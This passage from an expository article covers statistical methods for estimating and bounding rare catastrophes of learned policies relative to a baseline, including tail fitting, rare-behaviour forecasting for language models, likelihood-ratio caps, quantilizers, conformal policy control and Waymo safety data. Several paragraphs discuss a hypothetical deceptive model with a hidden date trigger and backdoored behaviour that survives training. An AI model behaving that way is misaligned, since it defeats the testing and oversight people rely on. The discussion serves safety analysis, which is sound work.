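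Importance sampling doesn't avoid this difficulty. Wu and Hilton (2025) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input. When the search fails, the estimate is likely to be zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

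Subset simulation can help when outcomes worsen gradually before a catastrophe. The tester runs 1,000 random scenarios, keeps the worst 100, and makes small random changes to these to generate 1,000 new scenarios. The tester accepts a change only if the result is still at least as bad as the cut-off for the worst 100, and chooses changes so that the scenarios keep their real relative frequencies. The process is then repeated. After three steps, the cut-off is at about the worst 0.1% of the original distribution, because $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The estimated probability of a catastrophe is the product of the fractions kept.

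Eshra and colleagues used this method to find prompts that make language models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, with as few as 200 runs per model. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so the resulting rates can be used to compare models but don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour. The method also needs a graded measure of harm. Uesato and colleagues rejected it for their agents because they recorded only whether a run ended in failure, which left no near misses for the method to use.

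### Fitting the tail

Extreme value theory uses bad but not catastrophic outcomes to estimate the probability of worse ones. The tester chooses a high threshold $u$ and looks at the excesses $C - u$ of the runs that exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution when the threshold is high enough:

$$P(C - u > y \mid C > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

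The scale $\sigma$ stretches the curve, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail falls off. If $\xi$ is negative, costs have a maximum. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and when $\xi$ is positive the tail is heavier than that. The mean excess is $\sigma/(1-\xi)$, which is finite only if $\xi$ is below 1. The fitted curve also gives the CVaR for any fraction $\beta$ smaller than $P(C > u)$:

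$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{s^\xi - 1}{\xi}\right], \qquad s = \frac{P(C > u)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose costs vary continuously and 100 of 10,000 runs cost more than 10, exceeding it by 10 on average. The CVaR for the worst 1% is then 20, whatever the shape of the tail. The table shows how the more extreme part of the tail changes with its shape if the mean excess stays at 10.

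| Shape $\xi$ | Highest possible cost | Runs per million costing over 100 | CVaR, worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | No limit | 1.2 | 66 |
| 0.2 | No limit | 28 | 96 |
| 0.4 | No limit | 77 | 153 |

With $k$ excesses, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. For an estimate of 0.2 from 100 excesses, this is 0.12, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. The data are therefore compatible with the last three rows of the table, in which the rate of costs above 100 varies by a factor of more than 60. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 160,000 runs.

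A low threshold gives more excesses to fit, though many come from ordinary outcomes that may not follow the curve. But raising the threshold from 10 to 20 in the row with $\xi = 0.2$ would leave only about 33 excesses and increase the standard error to 0.21. Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose the threshold automatically with a series of goodness-of-fit tests, but acknowledge that passing such a test doesn't prove the tail has this form.

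They used the fitted tail to train a neural network that hedges an option by trading the underlying asset to offset what the option's seller may have to pay. The simulated market occasionally jumps upwards, which makes that payment large. They trained one network to minimise the CVaR of the worst 0.1% of losses, estimated directly from the sample, and another to minimise the same quantity estimated from a generalised Pareto fit.

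On 100,000 ordinary market paths, the two networks performed almost equally. Both had a mean hedging error of −1.31, and their largest errors were 50.1 with direct estimation and 48.8 with the fitted tail. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the networks on 3,000 paths selected from the 0.1% with the highest option payments. On these, the fitted tail reduced the mean error from 17.5 to 10.0 and the largest error from 114 to 84.

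They caution that this doesn't show an equal reduction in overall risk. Such paths occur once in 1,000, so the improvement changes the overall mean by less than 0.01. A network also doesn't necessarily lose most on the paths with the highest payments. In their earlier training experiment, both methods reached a similar CVaR for the worst 0.1% of losses on validation data. The results suggest that fitting the tail can help in extreme markets, but not that it lowers CVaR, which it was meant to do.

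### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A tester can measure how close a prompt comes to making a language model fail, even when the model answers it safely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability $p$ that each prompt produces a harmful reply and convert it into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is often nearly linear in $\psi$, which is the case $\xi = 0$ for the distribution of scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to predict the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment.

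Most of the tests used machine-written requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, and measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When 900 prompts were used to forecast this probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

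A developer could use a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten to see that a dangerous prompt is likely to appear after release. Checking a dominance constraint requires more precision, because the learned policy's catastrophe rate in the running example is only twice the baseline's. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model.

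Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error in these forecasts into three parts:

- random noise in the highest test scores
- curvature, when the true tail bends away from the fitted line
- rare kinds of prompt that appear in deployment but not in the test

The third always pushes the forecast down. Real user prompts marked as toxic were scored by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models tested, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low.

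One proposed solution is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. Training repeatedly splits a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. For an agent that had to avoid traps in a grid, the factor was 14, but ordinary training for higher reward achieved about the same reduction.

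A model can become more predictable while becoming less safe. In one version of the password experiment without a safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore ignores adjustments that would improve the forecast by making a task riskier. With this safeguard, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, as it did when they trained the model directly to reduce risk.

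The method needs a large set of scored tasks during training, and it was tested only on new tasks of the same kinds. It can make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, but there is no evidence yet that it does so for kinds that never appeared in training.

### Why both tails matter

These estimates can bound a learned policy's risk relative to a baseline only if the company also knows or estimates the baseline's tail risk. If it estimates both risks, the errors may not cancel.

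Suppose the baseline costs more than 10 in 1% of runs and the learned policy does so in only 0.5%. When either policy exceeds 10, it does so by 10 on average, but the tail's shape parameter is 0.2 for the baseline and 0.3 for the learned policy. The learned policy is then less likely than the baseline to exceed any given cost from 10 to about 107, but more likely to exceed any higher cost. It is about 20 times as likely to cost more than 1,000. With 10,000 runs of each policy, the estimated difference of 0.1 in shape would have a standard error of about 0.22, which is too large to tell which policy has the heavier tail.

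If the fitted curves are correct, the policy with the larger positive shape parameter is always more dangerous at high enough costs, however rarely it exceeds the threshold. Unlike a sample alone, the curves can therefore show whether one policy dominates the other at every cost level. But the result depends on the shape parameter, which the company can barely estimate.

Importance sampling can also skew the comparison between the learned policy and the baseline. Prompts designed to expose the learned policy's weaknesses may miss the baseline's, so the baseline looks safer than it is and the company rejects a good policy. Prompts collected from the baseline's past failures can make the learned policy look too safe and lead the company to approve a dangerous one. The tester needs a sampling distribution that covers both policies' failures, or a separate one for each.

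The direction of an error matters too. Parulekar and Liu found that a method that tends to overestimate rare probabilities can be preferable when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. That makes sense when bounding a single policy's risk, but in a comparison, overestimating the baseline's tail risk makes the learned policy more likely to pass. A cautious comparison therefore uses an upper bound on the learned policy's risk and a lower bound on the baseline's.

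### Catastrophes with a different cause

Extrapolation assumes that catastrophes are more extreme versions of the failures in the test. This is plausible for a driving program if its collisions happen the same way as its near misses, except that the car brakes slightly later. The assumption fails when a catastrophe has a separate cause, because the milder failures then contain no information about it.

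Suppose a policy's ordinary failures follow the row with $\xi = 0$ in the table, but a software fault also causes a disaster with a cost of 1,000 once in 100,000 runs. A test of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If it does, a curve fitted to the recorded failures would put the rate of costs above 100 at about 1.2 per million runs, when the true rate is about 11, and would imply that a cost of 1,000 is practically impossible. A goodness-of-fit test wouldn't reveal the error, because the curve fits the recorded failures well.

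Any test that omits a class of events has the same problem, but here the fault can occur in the test and is too rare to appear. Schwarzer and Niekum designed their password experiment so that only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks. A test of 44 prompts therefore contained none 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 contained at least one 94% of the time. Their forecasts from ordinary prompts were far too low until they trained the model on both ordinary prompts and strong attacks.

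A model could also behave normally until it recognises a particular trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that misbehaves only once it detects that the year is 2032. Its minor mistakes in earlier years could not be used to predict what it will do then. Importance sampling could estimate the risk only if someone thought to test the model with that date and knew how often the model would encounter it.

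Hilton thinks examining the model's internal workings is more promising than studying only its replies. One approach is to fit a distribution to the model's activations and calculate how likely they are to reach a region that produces a dangerous output, even if no one has found an input that does so. In Wu and Hilton's tests on small language models, this worked better than random sampling but not as well as importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu developed a version that moves towards the dangerous region in steps, and tested it on models with one, two and four layers. Its accuracy still depends on how well the fitted distribution describes activations far from those that ordinary inputs produce, and a hidden trigger might produce such activations.

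## Can a bound cover outcomes that were never sampled?

A company can bound the harm even from a hidden trigger by limiting what the learned policy does instead of measuring the results. If no action is much more common under the learned policy than under the baseline, then no disaster can be much more common either, including disasters nobody has thought of.

### The likelihood-ratio cap

A likelihood-ratio cap limits how many times more probable the learned policy $\pi$ may make any action than the baseline $\pi_0$ does. For some number $\beta \ge 1$, it requires

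$$\pi(a \mid x) \le \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x) \quad \text{for every situation } x \text{ and action } a.$$

Let $E$ be any outcome, such as a cost above 100, and let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$. If each run involves a single decision, then

$$P_\pi(E) = \sum_{x,a} p(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)\,P(E \mid x,a) \;\le\; \beta \sum_{x,a} p(x)\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\,P(E \mid x,a) = \beta\,P_0(E).$$

The probability of $E$ after a given action in a given situation is the same whichever policy chose the action. The inequality holds even if that probability is unknown and $E$ has never been observed.

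The bound applies at every cost level, so the learned policy is at most $\beta$ times as likely as the baseline to exceed any given cost, and its expected excess over that cost is at most $\beta$ times the baseline's. Its CVaR for the worst 1% of runs is at most the baseline's CVaR for the worst $1/\beta$ percent. In the running example, the cap is 2, so the limit is the baseline's CVaR for the worst 0.5%, which is 28. The learned policy's CVaR for the worst 1% equals this limit.

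The cap is therefore weaker than dominance. A cap of 2 allows up to twice as many catastrophes as the baseline, so it can't rule out the learned policy in the example. Lowering the cap $\beta$ to 1 doesn't help. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so only the baseline itself would then meet the cap.

A cap is more useful when the baseline is safer than it needs to be. If the company can accept catastrophes in 0.1% of runs and its baseline causes them in 0.01%, it can set $\beta$ to 10. Showing with 95% confidence that the baseline is that safe takes about 30,000 baseline runs without a catastrophe, but no runs of the learned policy. If the baseline has been in service for a long time, its record may already provide this evidence.

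The cap limits good outcomes as much as bad ones. If the baseline solves a difficult problem in 1% of attempts, a policy with a cap of 2 can solve it in at most 2%.

### Caps over many steps

When a policy makes several decisions in a run, the ratios multiply. A cap of $b$ on each of $H$ steps gives

$$P_\pi(E) \le b^H P_0(E).$$

If a policy is allowed to make each action up to 10% more probable than the baseline does, then over 50 steps it could make an outcome $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, times as probable. To keep the factor for the whole run at 2, the company would have to cap each step's factor at about 1.014.

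The factor of 117 is a worst case, in which the catastrophe requires a particular action at each of the 50 steps. If a single rare mistake at any step is enough to cause it and the policies otherwise behave alike, making that mistake 10% more likely raises the catastrophe rate by only about 10%. But the company can rely on the smaller figure only if it knows how catastrophes happen.

A chatbot's developer can avoid compounding within a reply by calculating the probability of the whole reply under both models and capping the ratio directly. The caps still compound over a conversation with several turns, and from one release to the next. If each of five successive models has a cap of 2 relative to the one before, the fifth may be up to 32 times as likely as the original baseline to cause a given disaster.

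### Why limiting KL divergence is not enough

RAD and many other training methods penalise the KL divergence between the learned policy and the baseline. This is the average, over the learned policy's actions, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Since this is an average, a few actions can have enormous ratios while the total stays small. If an event has probability $p$ under the baseline and $r$ under the learned policy, a KL limit of $K$ guarantees only that

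$$r\log\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-p} \le K.$$

With a limit of one nat, an event's probability can rise from one in a million under the baseline to about 9.5% under the learned policy. This 95,000-fold increase is possible because the limit applies to an average, and the other 90.5% of outcomes become only slightly less probable and contribute almost nothing to it.

Even a KL limit of 0.01 nats would let the catastrophe rate in the running example rise from 0.1% to about 0.8%. A likelihood-ratio cap of $\beta$ always keeps the KL divergence at or below $\log\beta$, so a cap of about 2.72 also meets the one-nat limit. Under that cap, however, the probability of the one-in-a-million event can rise only to about 2.72 in a million.

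### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an early form of the cap in 2015. She was concerned about systems maximising a score that leaves out something people care about. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

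A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected score and samples from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, keeping their relative probabilities. Each action in that fraction becomes $1/q$ times as probable as before and the rest get probability zero, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. That limit is ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) uses the term "implicit loss" for the harm that the score leaves out.

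A quantilizer's risk reaches its upper bound when the harmful actions all score well enough to be in the fraction it samples from. If 0.1% of a human trader's actions would cause a crash and all of them are among the most profitable tenth, they make up 1% of the actions a 0.1-quantilizer takes.

According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost bound. A designer who doesn't know which actions are harmful has to allow for any single action being the only harmful one. To keep expected cost within $1/q$ times the baseline's in every such case, the policy can give no action more than $1/q$ times its baseline probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

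A simple approximation is to draw 100 actions from the baseline, rank them, and choose at random among the best ten. The chance of choosing a harmful action is at most ten times the baseline's, because the expected number of harmful actions among the 100 draws is 100 times the baseline's chance of choosing one, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being selected. By the same reasoning, if the system takes the best of $n$ draws, the chance is at most $n$ times the baseline's.

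Taylor also noted that the guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution, and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Risk again compounds with repetition, since three successive decisions by a 0.1-quantilizer could multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 1,000.

### Choosing the cap from data

A developer usually knows how much risk is acceptable but not which value of $\beta$ will achieve it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses $\beta$ using records of the baseline. The user sets a tolerance $\alpha$ for the expected loss, where the loss ranges from 0 to a known maximum $B$. The baseline's expected loss must be at most $\alpha$, but the learned policy can come from any training method.

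The method reduces the probability of every action that the learned policy makes more than $\beta$ times as probable as the baseline does, then rescales the result:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) = \frac{\min\{\pi(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\}}{\psi(\beta)}.$$

The divisor $\psi(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The clipped policy equals the baseline when $\beta$ is small enough and the learned policy when $\beta$ is large enough.

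Rescaling raises the cap on the final policy from $\beta$ to $\beta/\psi(\beta)$. For example, the baseline might take a shortcut in 1% of cases and the learned policy in 90%. With $\beta = 5$, clipping leaves a weight of 0.05 on the shortcut and 0.10 on the alternative. After rescaling, the final policy takes the shortcut a third of the time, 33 times as often as the baseline. Limiting the shortcut to twice the baseline's rate would require a $\beta$ of about 0.2.

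The calibration has four steps:

1. Run the baseline and record each action, its loss and its probability under both policies. Keep some of these runs out of training.
2. Start with a very small $\beta$. Reweight these runs for the clipped policy, as with the baseline's logs earlier, and call the weights $w_i$.
3. Add one imaginary run with the worst possible loss $B$ and the largest weight $w_{\max}$ that any action could have.
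4. If the weighted average loss is at most $\alpha$, try a slightly larger $\beta$. Stop at the first failure and use the last value that passed.

With $n$ calibration runs and losses $\ell_i$, the check in the last step is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ell_i + w_{\max}B}{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha.$$

The direction of the search matters because the estimated risk can fall as well as rise when $\beta$ increases. A search that could skip over failures might find an aggressive policy that looks safe by chance. In later rounds, the records come from several earlier policies, so the weights compare the new policy with a mixture of them.

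The system chooses each action by rejection sampling. It proposes an action from the learned policy and accepts it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\pi_0/\pi\}$, repeating until it accepts one. In the shortcut example, it accepts about 6% of proposed shortcuts and every proposed alternative, so it needs about seven proposals per action. When $\beta$ is small, proposing from the baseline can be faster. A developer can change the tolerance without retraining either policy, but each action takes more computation.

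### What the guarantee covers

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the resulting policy satisfies

$$E[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average proportional change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration run replaces another. The result holds for finite samples and doesn't require the loss to rise steadily with $\beta$. It does require exact weights. These are too expensive to compute over several rounds, and the implementation approximates them and estimates $w_{\max}$ from samples.

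The guarantee limits an average, and a rare catastrophe may add little to it. The learned policy in the running example would therefore pass if the company set $\alpha$ to the baseline's mean cost.

The company could instead set the loss to 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, with a tolerance of 0.1%. If the largest weight is 10 and the average weight is 1, the imaginary run alone uses up the whole tolerance unless there are at least about 10,000 calibration runs. But a baseline with a true catastrophe rate of 0.1% should have about ten catastrophes in that many runs. That baseline would itself fail the check 54% of the time, and the method would then keep the baseline. The learned policy gains much freedom to depart from the baseline only if the baseline's catastrophe rate is clearly below the tolerance.

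The extra term in the guarantee also matters more for rare events. If replacing one run changes $\beta$ by 1% on average, the term is about 0.01. This adds little to a tolerance of 20%, but it raises the bound on the catastrophe rate from 0.1% to 1.1%.

The average covers both possible calibration samples and future runs, so an unlucky sample can produce a policy that exceeds the tolerance. High-confidence policy improvement, described earlier, instead limits the probability of producing such a policy.

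### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the method's rule for choosing a setting, but not the cap on a policy. Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 5,000 medical questions, with each answer divided into separate claims. They removed claims below a confidence threshold and defined the loss as the share of remaining claims that were false. The average loss over 25 random splits of the data stayed within every tolerance from 0.5% to 10%. The method kept at least as many of the true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

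In the second, a program chose which records to label for training a prediction model, using datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. Unusual records were informative but more likely to break an artificial safety rule. The program started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and selected ten more. The method kept the violation rate at the 20% limit while prediction error fell, and in some cases the error was lower than without the limit.

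The third test used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols, a synthetic stand-in for designing proteins. Without the cap, more than 80% of the model's sequences soon broke the feasibility rules. The cap controlled this rate, and with tolerances above 60% the model also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. In a further test in the paper's appendix, on a two-dimensional search problem, the cap kept violations well below a 40% tolerance, while a standard method exceeded it.

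These results are good evidence that the method can control common failures while keeping some of the benefits of training, but they are little evidence about catastrophes. The tests of the policy cap used tolerances at least 200 times the baseline's catastrophe rate in the running example, and every infeasible sequence counted the same, however bad it was.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

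Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) limits the learned policy only where there are few records. If an action was recorded in a state fewer times than a set threshold, the learned policy must take that action there with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability in that state goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated return.

SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return is at most a chosen amount below the baseline's. This can require a very high threshold for the number of records of each action in each state. For a problem with 100 states, four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) puts the threshold at about 87 million records to ensure, with 95% confidence,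 a loss in return of no more than 1.

In practice, researchers often choose the threshold by hand and then calculate the possible loss. With a threshold of 100 records in the same problem, the best bound that Engelen and colleagues cite allows a loss of more than 700, although no two policies' returns can differ by more than 40. They reduce the data needed by pooling records from situations known to have the same probabilities, such as the failure rate of one component in several robot configurations. In their tests, this and related techniques improved data efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

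SPIBB's guarantee concerns average return and doesn't prevent rare catastrophes, even in states with many records. An action that causes a catastrophe once in 500 uses has an 82% chance of causing none in 100 records. SPIBB would then treat the action as well understood and might choose it every time.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield to SPIBB. The shield forbids actions that could make the system too likely to reach an unsafe state. The designer must specify the unsafe states, the target states and every possible transition, but not the transitions' probabilities. The method estimates those probabilities from the baseline's records and puts an interval around each one. For each action, it then calculates the best chance of reaching a target safely after taking it, assuming the worst probabilities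 within the intervals, and forbids the action if that chance is below a threshold. SPIBB chooses among the remaining actions.

This can protect against an unsafe state that never appears in the records, because the designer has already listed it. The protection depends on the width of the intervals. If there are 1,000 possible transitions and the company wants 95% confidence in all their intervals at once, 10,000 records of an action give a margin of about 2.3 percentage points on each side. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 5.3 million records. If the designer knows that a transition is impossible, they can set its probability to zero without any data.

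The shield also does not account for risks the system has already taken. With a threshold of 99%, a policy could take a 1% risk, survive, and then take another. Fifty such risks add up to a 39% chance of disaster. Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four benchmark problems and found that in most cases it prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

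### Dominance for every nearby distribution

The company could also keep the dominance constraint but require it to hold for situations that differ from those in its sample. Distributionally robust dominance does this by choosing a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of scenario distributions around the sampled one and requiring

$$E_Q[(C_\pi-\eta)_+] \le E_Q[(C_0-\eta)_+] \quad \text{for every } \eta \text{ and every } Q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

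If the set contains the true distribution, the learned policy dominates the baseline under that distribution. One option is to include every distribution within a certain KL divergence of the sample. These distributions only reweight the recorded scenarios, so a catastrophe missing from the sample has probability zero under all of them and the constraint can't account for it.

Another option lets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the scenarios be anything. In the running example, the worst possibility is that the learned policy has a catastrophe in all of these scenarios and the baseline has none. If the highest possible cost is 100, the learned policy's recorded catastrophe rate must then be lower than the baseline's by slightly more than $\varepsilon$. If the baseline's recorded rate is 0.1% and $\varepsilon = 0.05\%$, the highest recorded rate at which the learned policy passes is just under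 0.05%.

A company that suspects 1% of real use will involve situations missing from its test would have to set $\varepsilon$ to 1%. No policy could then pass based on its recorded costs, because even one with no catastrophes is only 0.1 percentage points better than the baseline. The learned policy also can't pass if it might cause a disaster costing 1,000 that appears in neither policy's records, because the baseline has no recorded excess at cost levels above 100 to offset it. As with the earlier impossibility results, the company has to rule out such disasters by some other means or check only up to a lower cost level.

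A third option assumes that scenarios change only slightly, by limiting the average distance between the old and new ones. The company then needs a measure of distance and a limit on how quickly cost changes with it. If cost changes by at most 50 per unit of distance and scenarios move by 0.001 on average, each policy's expected excess can shift by up to 0.05. The guarantee then needs a margin of 0.1 to cover shifts in both policies, but at a cost level of 10, even a policy with no catastrophes is ahead of the baseline by only 0.09. For a chatbot, it is also doubtful that there is a limit on how quickly cost changes, because changing a few words in a prompt can turn a refusal into a dangerous answer.

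### What can break these bounds

If the baseline never takes an action, the cap and SPIBB both forbid it. This is safe, but the learned policy can't gain any ability that requires that action, and if the baseline always takes the same action in each situation, the learned policy can't differ from it. When the baseline is a careful human driver, the company doesn't know the driver's action probabilities and has to fit a model to the driver's behaviour. If the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a dangerous swerve that the driver would never make, a cap of 10 allows the learned policy to swerve up to once in 1,000 times.

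Because the cap applies in every situation, it still holds after some changes in the environment, and the learned policy remains at most $\beta$ times as dangerous as the baseline would be in the new conditions. But if a move to a new country raises the baseline's catastrophe rate from 0.1% to 1%, a cap of 2 allows a rate of 2% instead of 0.2%. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that conformal policy control may need recalibration after such a change. The shield's intervals may also no longer contain the true probabilities. Robust dominance still holds only if the new distribution lies within the chosen set.

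Even the cap's relative bound can fail if other people respond to the policy. Attackers might study the learned policy and find a way to exploit an action that was harmless when the baseline took it. The proof assumes that an action has the same consequences under both policies, which would no longer be true.

The cap has a more basic problem when the baseline's catastrophe rate is unknown, because a limit of twice that rate is then unknown too. SPIBB has a similar weakness, since it falls back on the baseline in the situations with the fewest records. If a supervised language model already contains a hidden trigger and further training doesn't change the triggered behavior, the likelihood ratio for that behavior is 1, which meets any cap. Years of safe service would be some evidence against triggers that users had many chances to set off, but not against one that activates only on a future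 date.

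## What do comparisons with a baseline show in practice?

Human drivers are one of the few baselines whose catastrophe rate is well known. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and the authorities count the deaths. The death rate for driverless cars is much harder to estimate, because even a large fleet covers a tiny fraction of that distance.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule as for a test with no catastrophes, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within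 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to recent US figures, the two distances would be 250 million and 8 billion miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has passed the shorter distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its cars' crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from its published percentages.

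| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

All three reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Three serious crashes is a small count, so the long-run average over this distance could plausibly be as high as nine, but even nine would be about 85% below the human figure. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

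The comparison depends on how Waymo calculates the human crash rate. It starts with police records from the counties where its cars operate and counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then weights each part of a county by how much its cars drive there, because dense areas have more crashes. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate because about 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes for underreporting, so their reductions may be understated. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

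These choices can't explain away the result for serious crashes. The human rate ranges from 0.10 serious crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. Even at Phoenix's rate, human drivers would have had about 27 serious crashes over Waymo's distance.

The human figure also includes drunk and distracted drivers, whom the UK's proposed standard of a careful and competent driver would exclude. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for careful drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. But to match Waymo's three serious crashes, careful drivers would need a crash rate about one-nineteenth of the average driver's.

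It is not settled whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so the published figures don't show how many of the three crashes were fatal. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 3.3 deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would just reach 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A single death would put the fleet below 95%, because human drivers would have at most one death about 16% of the time. If driverless cars had half the human death rate, they would need about 1.7 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing any improvement.

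Even these figures are rough, because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths, while Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes. The average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo vehicles in crashes per mile could make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

Small counts also make it hard to draw conclusions about serious crashes in individual cities. Over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, both statistically significant. It had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.2 over the same distance, and would have had none about 30% of the time.

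The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with the 13 human drivers would have had, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters for tail risk because head-on crashes are often severe.

The miles come from many versions of the software, so they describe the average version rather than the latest one. A new fault could affect every car at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently. The record so far doesn't bound the harm such a fault could cause.

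### A security algorithm from the Vietnam War

A new policy can improve outcomes overall but worsen them for some groups. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) studies this problem with data from the Vietnam War. The US military's Hamlet Evaluation System used fixed tables to combine 169 indicators into a security score from 1 to 5 for each region. Air force commanders consulted the scores when choosing targets, and a lower score made a region more likely to be bombed. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared regions just above and below the cut-offs between scores. They found that the air strikes were largely counterproductive, increasing insurgent activity and reducing civic engagement.

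Jia and colleagues asked whether the military could have used the data available at the time to design better tables without making too many regions worse off. Their measure, average conditional risk, is the share of the population in groups that do worse on average under the new policy. In terms of costs,

$$R(\pi,\pi_0) = P_X\big(E[C_\pi \mid X] > E[C_0 \mid X]\big),$$

where $X$ is the set of recorded characteristics that defines a group, such as a region's economic and military scores.

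One example has two groups of equal size. One policy improves the first group's expected outcome by 4 and worsens the second's by 2, and another improves both by 1. Both policies raise the overall average by 1, but the average conditional risk is 50% for the first policy and zero for the second. More data would make these figures more precise but wouldn't remove the first policy's harm to the second group.

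The true effects are unknown, so the method estimates them in three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that gives a range of plausible effects for each group and each possible decision.
2. For each decision, calculate the expected improvement over the baseline's decision and the probability that it is worse.
3. Choose the policy with the largest average improvement whose average probability of doing worse is at most a chosen limit $\epsilon$.

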